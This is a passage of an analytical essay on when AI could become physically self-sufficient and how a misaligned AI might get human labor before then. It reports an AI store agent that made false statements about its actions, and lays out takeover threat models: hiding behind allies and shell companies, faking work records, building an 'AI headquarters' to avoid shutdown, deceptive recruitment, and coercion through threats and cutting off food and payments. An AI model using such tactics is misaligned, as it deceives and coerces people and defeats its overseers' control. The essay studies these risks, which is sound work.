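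The table gives the year for each case. In the first row, a robot works 2,000 hours a year at a person's speed and lasts three years. Each of the other rows changes only the assumptions listed in it. If a robot's lifetime extends back before 2031, the calculation uses the actual growth in those earlier years instead of the formula.

| Assumption | 2 million a year in 2030 | 7.5 million a year | 15 million a year |
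|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours a year, lasts three years | 2034 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Lasts one year | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |
| Lasts ten years | 2034 | 2032 | 2031 |
| Works 6,000 hours a year | 2032 | 2031 | 2030 |
| Works 6,000 hours a year, lasts one year | 2033 | 2031 | 2031 |
| Works at half a person's speed | 2035 | 2033 | 2032 |
| Production doubles every two years after 2030 | 2037 | 2033 | 2032 |
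| Production stops growing after 2030 | Never | Never | 2032 |

How long robots last makes little difference while production is growing fast, because most of them are new. Even robots that wear out after a year delay the date by less than a year. A robot that works 6,000 hours a year and fails after one year does the same total work as one that works 2,000 hours a year for three years, but it does the work sooner, which brings the date forward by nine or ten months.

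Once production levels off, the size of the robot workforce depends on how long each robot lasts. Factories that make 7.5 million robots a year can sustain at most 22.5 million if each lasts three years, and 75 million if each lasts ten. Lee's worry about robots that break down is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a robot workforce could be maintained than to doubt that one could be built quickly.

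The dates are more sensitive to how the robots are used. Owners would want many of them for homes, shops and armies. If only a quarter went into the AI production stack, the dates in the first row would be almost two years later. Each year that capable robots were delayed beyond 2027 would add about another year. The stack would need more than 30 million robots if the minimum workforce were larger, and fewer if specialised machines did much of the work.

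### Robots that build robots

Epoch AI's study stops where robots begin to speed up their own production. Binder's estimate starts there. He assumes that AI can already do all cognitive work and that robots can do all physical work, and asks how fast an economy could grow if it made its own workers. His method has four steps:

1. Take the input-output tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and work out what each industry uses up to make a dollar's worth of goods.
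2. Add the buildings and machines that each industry needs, and the rate at which they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots, at about $30,000 each, and with computing.
4. Put everything the economy makes into new capacity, and find the mix of industries that lets all of them grow together at the fastest possible rate.

John von Neumann showed how to do the last step. In an economy with one industry, if $100 of machines can make $80 of new machines a year on top of replacing their own wear, and each new machine starts work at once, the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.8 years, or about ten months.

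For the real tables, Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) gives a growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, which means doubling every 15 months. If factories run around the clock, the rate is 0.79 and the doubling time is 10.5 months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lowers the round-the-clock rate to 0.68, a doubling time of about a year, because new buildings and machines take time to come into use. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years at today's costs.

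All these figures describe physical output and assume no new technology beyond the automation itself, so Binder considers them conservative. A factory without people needs no offices, and its vehicles need no driver's cabs, so the same output would take less equipment.

### Why the first doublings are slow

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. The present American economy makes mainly consumer goods and services, so it has to build the factories that make machines before it can grow at full speed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models this change industry by industry and uses energy production to measure the size of the economy, because everything needs energy. Machinery output doubles within months because the economy makes so little of it now. Energy production takes four to five years to double, allowing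 for construction time and some growth in consumption, because power plants are expensive and energy is already a large industry. At a 50% savings rate and a half-year construction lag, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

Robots multiply faster than energy output because they start from almost nothing. In a version of the model with factories running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The middle column of the table above shows about 16 million robots after four years, so the two approaches give similar results for the early build-up.

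A simpler version of the model shows how much the initial investment matters. Suppose an economy with yearly output *Y* invests a share *s* of it in a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. After *t* years, the automated sector's capital is:

*K*(*t*) = (*sY* / *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

If *s*, the share of output invested, is 13%, roughly what the United States spends on buildings and equipment, total output doubles in about five years. If *s* is 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only seven years because the automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output. A few determined companies could therefore start an industrial expansion even if everybody else ignored it, provided their factories could make or buy everything they needed.

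The model also suggests that a misaligned AI would speed up growth very little by taking what people consume. Growth hardly accelerates once the economy reinvests more than about 70% of its output, because the factories that make machines can't expand any faster. An AI seeking fast growth might do better to leave people at work during the first few years.

A commenter who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview by Moorhouse (2026), thinks Binder has shown that such growth is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The criticism is fair, because Binder assumes full automation from the start. He does argue that although regulation would slow the robots down, a state or country that banned them would fall behind its neighbors and would always be tempted to allow them. Slow adoption would cause a delay of a few years, which he considers small next to the uncertainty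 about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

Chips are a harder problem for the argument. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect growth, because they make up a small part of total output. But a cheap item can still delay everything else if spending more doesn't speed up its production. His model of the transition divides the economy into only 71 industries, so it groups EUV scanners with excavators and lathes as machinery. An automated economy might quickly double its output of excavators while waiting years for ASML's suppliers to double theirs, and an AI that wants to replace its own hardware depends more on the scanners than on average machinery output.

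### A second estimate of the robot doubling time

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note that Forethought calls rough, estimates how long the stock of robots and other automated machines would take to double. The most recent doubling took six years. With today's physical technology and abundant AI to run the machines, Forethought expects the stock to double in about a year.

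American factories produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of their physical capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to make new capital worth as much as they already have. Forethought shortens this estimate to a year or less because automated factories could run day and night under better management.

The other calculation starts from wages. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity would do about $240,000 of manual work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and robots that doubled in number every few months would constantly need new factories. Including the cost of those factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper AI labor lowers it again to about one year.

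The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because he helped suggest the first method to Forethought. Forethought is less definite in an appendix, where it expects initial doublings to take "a few years". To check whether such growth is realistic, it notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

Forethought expects growth to speed up with experience, so that the doubling time would halve after the number of robots had doubled one to five times. It also expects an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold without any new robots. In that stage, AI could build up industry very quickly and still depend entirely on people.

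### Installing robots throughout the stack

Once robots are built, companies still have to move them into each workplace, fit them to the equipment there and handle the tasks they can't do. A robot in a Shenzhen warehouse doesn't help an AI that needs a transformer repaired in Texas. Some of this deployment work can happen while factories are still expanding, but neither Epoch AI's study nor the table above includes it.

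Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new hardware takes decades to spread even after it works, and that people consistently underestimate how long this takes. In 1987 he heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German freeway, and in 2012 he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis. In 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars there. He says technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as electricity in homes and container shipping, each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so.

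The taxis also show that people can remain necessary after a machine takes over their main job. Brooks describes three groups who support Waymo's cars: customer agents who answer passengers, remote staff who tell a car what to do when its software can't work out how to proceed, and gig workers who come to shut doors that passengers have left open.

Lee expects the same in factories. In his discussion with Cotra, he predicts that companies will automate 95–99% of a job, hire someone to do the rest, and then expand the whole operation. If people still did one task in 20, as in Binder's example, a twentyfold rise in output would require as many workers as before. A rapid increase in robots could therefore leave AI systems as dependent on people as they are now.

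Binder replies that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled laborers than like cars or trains, because an employer can give them tasks without first redesigning the business. This argument is most convincing for software. A mine that buys robots still needs chargers, spare parts and perhaps wider tunnels. But historical adoption rates partly reflect high prices, permits and customers who saw no need to change. An AI that had already taken power could order companies to install robots and send them wherever it needed them most, though it would still have to wait for construction and transport.

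### Cotra's and Lee's forecasts

In January, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Self-sufficient AI* that AI could plausibly become self-sufficient within five to ten years. In June 2026, Cotra said this was more likely than not within ten years and could well happen sooner. Lee put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Neither appears to have published a new forecast since their discussion.

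Cotra expects AI companies to automate physical and digital work in parallel and AI systems to become much more intelligent. She also thinks robots are limited mainly by their software. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a trend of yearly doublings if everybody agreed that the robots were as good as human bodies.

Lee accepts that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he does not accept that reliability improves on a similar schedule. Ten years ago, Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. Under the assumptions in the first row of the table, producing 100 million robots would take about five to eight years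 from the jump in demand. Lee's estimate is longer partly because he does not assume that the first robots on sale are durable and cheap.

Most of the disagreement, however, is about when a good enough robot will exist. If building 30 million robots takes four to seven years, as in the first row, Cotra's forecast requires capable robots by about 2029 to 2032. Lee's median is 2076, and subtracting his 10 to 20 years puts his prototype between 2056 and 2066. Brooks's dates, which are only for hands, fall in between. He predicts that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040.

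Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research have moved much earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the project's November update, every author expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

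If Cotra is right about software, earlier research automation should bring self-sufficiency forward too, because the same AI systems could improve robot control. It would change Lee's view less, because he had already said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, and his doubts are about robot bodies. A car factory in Shanghai took eight months to get running, and faster research wouldn't shorten that kind of project unless AI also changed how people build factories.

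Shorter timelines for AI research could mean that a very capable AI depends on people for longer. Forethought expects physical growth to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI software, because companies can copy a finished AI at once but need years to make millions of robots. If AI became able to take over in 2028 and self-sufficient in 2034, the dependence would last six years. If the takeover date moved up a year to 2027, but self-sufficiency moved up only to mid-2033, it would last six and a half.

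Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Lee would see a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good, because cheap and reliable robots could do a lot with bad hands. Cotra would become less confident if general-purpose robot control stagnated. The production figures for 2026 are some evidence for Cotra's view, since shipments have about tripled in a year. They provide much less information about cost and repair, and a robot's ability to entertain park visitors doesn't show that robots can keep a fab running.

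### Routes that need few robots

All the dates so far depend on factories that make human-sized robots. An AI might instead develop much smaller machines that copy themselves, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. Researchers have proposed molecular machines that would build things by positioning atoms or molecules, and organisms engineered to do industrial work. If either could support computing and power generation, the number of humanoid robots would no longer matter.

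Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems producing small, partly biological machines that replicate, by directing people and robots in laboratories. She finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability. She and Lee disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than people could discover radically new technology. Forethought places such machines after robot factories in its sequence but allows that AI might develop them without an industrial expansion first.

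Living things are the best evidence that fast replication is possible. Some bacteria double in hours. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. Forethought uses these figures as a rough limit on how fast advanced machines might eventually multiply.

But bacteria, flies and rats only make more of themselves. Forethought points out that useful replicators would have to build the machines that build the rest of a modern economy. They might do this by following instructions from an AI, or by switching from copying themselves to building more complex equipment, though nobody has demonstrated either. An AI would still need computers, and *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that AI computation could not move into living tissue.

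Chemists have raised more basic objections to molecular machines. In a public debate with the engineer Eric Drexler in the early 2000s, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued that molecular "fingers" would be too thick to control all the atoms in a reaction and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers and pointed to the molecular machinery in cells. Cells build complicated molecules reliably, but they work in water with a limited range of materials, so they don't show that general-purpose molecular machines are possible. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such manufacturing might become.

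Brooks mentions molecular machines among past examples of technological hype. The hype doesn't mean they are physically impossible, but it does show that earlier predictions of when they would arrive were unreliable. Even a superintelligent AI would need experiments to find out which designs work, and at first people or ordinary robots would have to run them. More intelligence could reduce the number of experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

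Technologies other than robots could also make AI self-sufficient, so early dates are more likely than robot production alone would suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that robots make AI self-sufficient by the end of 2031 and an independent 10% chance that some other technology does. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, and most of it comes from the other technology, whose progress would not show up in robot shipments.

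Lee's uncertainty about biology widens the range in the other direction. He compares robots to airplanes, which outperform birds in many ways, although engineers still can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. If machines made of steel and plastic can't match bodies that heal, he thinks self-sufficient AI might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. An AI might depend on people indefinitely if it needed such a technology and couldn't find it, but it could become independent before factories had made many robots if it found a biological shortcut.

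## Getting people to work for an AI through pay, deception and persuasion

An AI that depends on people needs their work, but not necessarily their informed consent. When a technician replaces a failed power supply, every program on that server can run again, including any that the technician would object to. This is the central objection to the idea that an AI's dependence on people protects them. Even if Lee is right that self-sufficient AI is about 50 years away, a misaligned AI might get all the labor it needs before then.

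Leaving threats and force aside, people could end up working for a misaligned AI in four ways.

| Kind of cooperation | What the people know | What it costs the AI | How others could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary jobs | They work for a utility, a chipmaker or a data center, as before | Nothing extra, while customers pay for the AI | Only by finding out that the AI is misaligned |
| Hidden employer | What the task is, but not that an AI ordered it | Wages, and a person or company to sign contracts | Bank and identity checks, or a boss whom nobody has met |
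| False purpose | A cover story about what the work is for | Wages, and the trouble of keeping the story consistent | Workers compare notes, or the product doesn't fit the story |
| Knowing allies | That they are helping an AI against other people's wishes | Money, promises or long persuasion, and the risk of asking the wrong person | Somebody refuses, quits or boasts |

One project could combine all four. Suppose an AI wants a data center that its developers don't know about. A knowing ally could own the company. An accountant hired by email could keep the books without learning who makes the decisions, and the builders could believe that the site will serve a video-game firm. The utility would supply power as it would to any new customer.

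### Jobs that people already do

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock imagines a not very bright AI working out how to turn people into servants. It decides to convince them that it is serving them, then gets them to build power plants, make advanced chips and mine rare earths. Stock's joke is that people already do all of this. Stock, a biophysicist, doesn't believe in AI doomsday scenarios, and his extract is an argument rather than evidence. But the thousands of workers who built the Stargate site in Texas took construction jobs without anyone having to deceive them.

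A misaligned AI does not have to pay for this labor or arrange any of it. It only has to stay useful enough for customers to keep paying and well-behaved enough for its developers to keep running it. In Stock's story, the AI waits 100 years while people build the robots that will replace them. A real AI might not get that long, since its developers could retrain or retire it.

Workers who maintain the power grid can't tell whether an AI it supplies is misaligned, because an electrical transformer looks the same either way, and the same line probably also supplies a hospital. Any warning would have to come from people who test the AI itself. Even after a takeover, many workers might carry on, either because the AI had taken control quietly and they didn't know, or because they still needed wages and electricity.

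People in ordinary jobs produce only what somebody already wants to buy, so an AI that wanted a weapon or a secret stock of chips would have to organize the work itself.

### How an AI without a body could get help

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists human labor among the means by which a misaligned AI might gain power. The AI could pay people, including people willing to break the law. It could promise them wealth, power or health, or win them over with lies or moral appeals. It could also coerce them.

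Carlsmith treats social influence as a separate means. An AI might lobby against rules that would expose it, back a politician or company that suits it, or spread mistrust so that institutions respond slowly. It might also steer research towards automated machinery that it could use later, which would shorten the time it depends on people. A research director who took the AI's advice to buy robots would find the case for them convincing and not see this purpose.

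He includes the list partly to show how many obstacles the AI could face. How much money it can raise depends on its starting position and its competitors. It might hide behind a shell company or impersonate people, but manufacturing takes buildings and equipment that others can see. He also points out that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services.

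Karnofsky estimates on Cold Takes that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number equals 5–10% of the world's working-age population. In his account, the copies could earn money online, but people could still switch off the servers. The AIs would therefore have reason to set up what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment undisturbed.

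To get a headquarters, the AIs would recruit a few people. Karnofsky suggests they could use manipulation, deception and threats, but also sincere offers, telling people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. The AIs would give the helpers inventions or instructions for making money, and the helpers would then rent servers and buy land in their own names. The authorities would see the headquarters as somebody's private property. The AIs might also do without a separate site by faking their work records, so that a company believed its servers were earning profits.

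A headquarters would protect the AIs from being switched off, but its servers would still wear out, and the replacements would come from the same fabs in Taiwan. The plan Karnofsky describes still works if the suppliers keep selling, because a few dozen allies could then draw on the labor of millions of people in ordinary jobs. His assumption that AIs around the world coordinate, including the ones people use for protection, is more doubtful. If a bank's own AI flagged the strange payments, investigators would soon visit the owner of the headquarters' land.

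### AI systems that have hired people

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup in San Francisco, gives AI agents real businesses to run and studies what goes wrong. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes the lab's shop, Andon Market. The lab signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It supervises them through security cameras, email and a phone line.

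Mona, an agent at the lab's café in Stockholm, applied for the permits, recognized that the café needed someone to make the coffee, advertised on Indeed and LinkedIn, and interviewed baristas by phone (Euronews, 2026). Each business has a lead agent, with other agents under it that handle purchasing, customers and logistics (Fortune, 2026).

Luna told applicants it was an AI if they asked but didn't always mention it first, according to Good Morning America. An applicant who didn't ask could have gone through part of the hiring process without knowing Luna was an AI.

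The agents have been better at hiring people than at managing them. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna issued warnings and arranged training but took no contractual action. It recommended dismissal only after the lab told it to search its memory for its own rules. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records that Luna also made false statements about its actions and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The shop had not made a profit by August. Mona's café took in just over $5,700 in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

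Andon Labs holds the shop's lease, employs the staff and guarantees their pay. People at the lab also reviewed the dismissal and carried it out. So the experiments show that an AI can recruit staff when someone else is the legal employer. An AI acting in secret would need someone to fill that role, such as the human ally in Karnofsky's account. It might also be a more capable manager than Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, not Anthropic's strongest model.

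RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for single tasks. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible that month. Software had posted 99 of them through the site's automated channels, but people can use those channels too, so an AI may not have chosen the tasks. The median pay was $25 per worker. The site's records listed the poster as human for all 99, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI had hired them.

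Willing workers were easy to find. Within two weeks the site reported 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 tasks drew more than 50,000 applications. Real work was much scarcer. Posters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone being hired. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. According to its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, the company has since found other paid work for people, including recording household chores to train robots, which could make human labor less necessary.

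Some of the tasks were attempts at fraud, such as opening accounts in bulk or standing in for someone else. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple text rules that flagged 52 suspicious tasks with one false alarm. Rules like these catch requests with suspicious wording, but they would not catch a request to change the filter in a cooling unit, which is the sort of help an AI would need to keep its hardware running.

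Wages would limit how many people an AI could hire. If each earned $20,000 a year, 30 million workers would cost $600 billion a year, which no employer could pay unnoticed. But a thousand workers at $50,000 each would cost $50 million a year, an ordinary payroll for a company.

### Workers with a cover story

People have already built organizations whose staff didn't know whom they served. In March 2020, Facebook removed a network of accounts that people in Ghana and Nigeria ran on behalf of people in Russia. The group in Ghana presented itself as a charity, and its staff posted about race and civil rights for an American audience. Facebook said some of the local people had taken part unwittingly.

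This case shows that people can do office work for an employer with a hidden purpose. Posting about civil rights for a sham charity feels much like doing it for a real one, so the work itself gave the staff little reason to investigate. The organizers were human, however, so the case doesn't show that an AI could set up such a group.

An easier kind of deception is to use people's names without their labor. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed real experts who had never agreed to appear. Anyone who finds their name on such a list can expose the deception, and the institute's posts reached few people.

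Lee's objection to the secret army scenario was that workers in a weapons factory would realize what they were making. That objection is good when the product reveals its purpose, but much weaker for AI hardware, because a data center built for a misaligned AI looks like any other data center. The builders could be told the truth about everything except who will control the computers, which builders rarely know anyway.

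### AI-directed labor

Cover stories are also easier to maintain when workers receive their instructions one step at a time. In AI-directed labor, an AI plans the work and people do the physical tasks. Forethought imagines manual workers carrying phones or other sensors with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch each job, give real-time advice, improve the process across the factory and change the schedule when something goes wrong.

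Forethought's estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold comes from multiplying three factors:

- More productive workers, about 2×. Within a firm, the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better-run organizations, about 3×. The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- More manual workers, about 2×. People whose office jobs AI has taken over could move into physical work.

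The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The factor for organizations is the easiest to doubt. A leading firm may owe its lead to newer machines, patents or a good location, which an AI can't give to every competitor through advice. The multiplication also leaves out materials, although a foundry crew that works twice as fast needs twice as much iron. Forethought says it is uncertain about the size of all these gains.

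If the estimate is even partly right, an AI would need fewer people. Moving office staff into factories raises total output but not output per worker, so only the first two factors reduce the number of workers needed. Together they multiply output per worker by about six, which would cut a minimum workforce of 30 million to 5 million for the same output, without any new robots.

The workers with cameras and earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discuss are a more extreme version. Lee thinks one AI model could run a whole society this way if people were willing. Whether they are may depend on how the arrangement comes about. Few people would volunteer to follow an AI's instructions for life, but many already accept jobs in which an app chooses their next delivery and route. Workers might also welcome an earpiece that explained how to fix a pump if the job paid well.

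Such workers would know that an AI was directing them, but they might never learn the purpose of their work if the AI told them only the next step. Luna's forgotten attendance policy suggests that today's agents would struggle to run a large crew for months, though guiding one repair takes far less memory.

### What the persuasion experiments found

To recruit people who know they are helping it, an AI would have to change their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI can change people's minds in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In their experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked with one of 19 AI models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

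Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, which gives little support to the fear that AI can find the one argument a particular person can't resist. After a month, people who had talked with GPT-4o retained 36–42% of the change.

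*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade others professionally or competitively. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

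The advantage came mostly from speed. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (a correlation of 0.05). This matters beyond politics because an AI with a cover story also needs people to miss what is false in it.

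In a follow-up with the same participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Opinions also don't reliably predict what people will do. In one test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

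Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and prompts that changed opinions most were no better than others at getting signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

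An AI would therefore do better to recruit people who already sympathize with it than to try to convert its opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and these participants were paid to have the conversation. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could get someone to break the law, quit a job or work for it for years.

### Attachment to AI systems

Some people talk with the same AI every day for months, which gives it far more influence than it would have in a single survey conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people.

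A few months earlier, such users had protested the removal of a model. When the company released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

The protests delayed the retirement of an AI model by about six months, and nobody had to recruit the protesters. But the protesters were asking a company to keep a product they liked, which is much less than obeying the product, and the company could overrule them. Attachment would be more useful to an AI that needed public sympathy or a few devoted helpers than to one that needed technicians, since there is no reason to expect people who love a chatbot to know how to service an EUV scanner.

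### From changed opinions to a workforce

Skeptics can fairly reply that changing an opinion by ten points is much easier than recruiting a skilled workforce around the world. Each fab needs particular teams, so an AI couldn't rely only on workers who agree with it. It would need nearly everyone on those teams, including people who dislike it. If an AI won over one in 1,000 of TSMC's more than 80,000 employees, it would have about 80 allies, enough to steal secrets or smuggle out chips but far too few to run a fab.

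Recruiting is also hard to keep secret. If one person in 100 says yes, an AI would have to approach 100,000 people to find 1,000 allies, and the 99,000 who declined would have heard some version of the offer. The AI could reduce this risk by starting with harmless conversation and revealing its aims only to people who seemed receptive. People also don't always take reports of strange chatbot messages seriously, which might help the AI.

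Large secret efforts leak even when the staff are loyal. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese covert influence effort with at least hundreds of staff. The company learned about it because one user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The reports suggested that the operators had carried out many operations before OpenAI found out.

If each person who knows a secret has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the probability that *n* people all keep it for the year is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 0.1%, an invented figure, that probability would be 90% for a hundred people, 37% for a thousand, less than one in 10,000 for ten thousand, and effectively zero for 30 million. An AI that told each ally only a small part of the plan would lose less from each leak, but this would not hide a conspiracy of millions.

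All these difficulties shrink if the AI needs fewer workers. If robots did most of the work and an AI could direct unskilled people through the rest, a thousand workers might be enough, although Lee doubts that the number will ever fall that low while people are still needed. A thousand is about one in every eight million people alive. If one in 1,000 of the users OpenAI counted as attached to ChatGPT were willing to move and take instructions, that would be 1,200 people. The AI would no longer need chip engineers, so it could choose people for their loyalty, and it could pay them from the profits of a medium-sized business.

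The skeptics' reply hardly applies to ordinary jobs. Nobody has to persuade a power-plant operator to go to work tomorrow, and the operator has no secret to leak. The AI's only secret is that it is misaligned, and even its developers may not know that. But an AI that relies on people doing ordinary jobs has to leave them with wages worth earning, shops to spend them in and a safe way to get to work. A plague that closed Taiwan's schools could empty its chip factories, even if nobody suspected that an AI had started the plague.

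## Getting people to work for an AI through threats and force

Some people would refuse to help a misaligned AI whatever it paid or argued, so it might try to coerce them by threatening to harm them, or something they care about, if they don't work for it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military strategy, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force. Brute force can seize, confine or kill people, but it cannot get anything that requires their own effort. Even an officer taking a man to jail may rely on coercion, using a painful hold that eases as long as the man walks.

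Robots could likewise drag an engineer into a fab, but they could not make her work out why a batch of wafers had failed. Military professionals tend to dislike that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, however unwilling, according to *Coercion Theory* (2020). An AI that relied on threats would still depend on people who could choose to refuse.

### What a threat needs

To threaten people, an AI needs to know what they value and have the power to harm them. It could do this harm without a body by publishing private messages, emptying a bank account, cutting off a town's electricity or giving orders to the police of a government it controlled.

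The victim also has to believe the threat. Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment* that the hardest part of deterring an enemy is keeping the threat from sounding like a bluff. Countries bluff, and they also make sincere threats and then change their minds.

For a threat to work, the victim has to expect that obeying will prevent the harm. Schelling wrote that the prospect of certain death may stun a man, "but it gives him no choice". This is a problem for an AI that plans to kill its workers once robots can replace them, because workers who suspect the plan have less to gain by obeying, though they might still obey to live a few more years.

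Finally, the AI has to be able to check what the victim did. If it can't tell good work from sabotage, it can't harm the victim only for sabotage.

A short calculation combines these conditions. Suppose obeying costs a worker *c*, in effort, danger or guilt, and the threatened harm is *h*. The AI notices disobedience with probability *d* and then carries out the threat with probability *r*. It harms workers who appear to obey with probability *q*, by mistake or because it never meant to spare them. Obeying is the better choice if:

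*c* < *d* × (*r* − *q*) × *h*

In an example with invented values, *c* is 10, *h* is 100, *r* is 80% and *q* is 10%. An AI always notices if a worker stays at home, so *d* is 1, the right-hand side is 70, and the worker turns up. If the AI notices careless work only one time in ten, the right-hand side falls to 7, below *c*, and the worker does better by turning up and working badly. If workers think the AI is 75% likely to kill them anyway, the right-hand side falls to 5 even if the AI notices everything, and they do better by staying at home.

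### When each side can cut off the other

An AI that needs human workers may also run services that people need. Suppose an AI schedules a country's food deliveries and runs its payment system, while people there run the power plants that supply the AI's data centers. The AI demands a new data center and the workers refuse. The AI then stops food deliveries and payments, and the people cut power to its data centers. The table uses invented figures for each side's reserves.

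| What the AI has | What people have | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel for 3 days | Food for 14 days | The AI gives way |
| A solar-powered site with spare parts for 2 years | Food for 14 days | People give way |
| The same solar-powered site | Food for 14 days, and a way to deliver food without the AI after 10 | People hold out, and the AI gets no new data center |
| Diesel for 3 days, and the ability to cut off one town at a time | Food for 14 days, but no reply except a national blackout | Each town may give way separately |

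In the first two rows, the side with the smaller reserve loses. If both sides know the figures, the weaker one has reason to give in before anything stops. Schelling similarly described the Algerian war as a contest over who would first find the pain unendurable. In the third row, the AI survives but gains nothing, because people have learned to manage without it.

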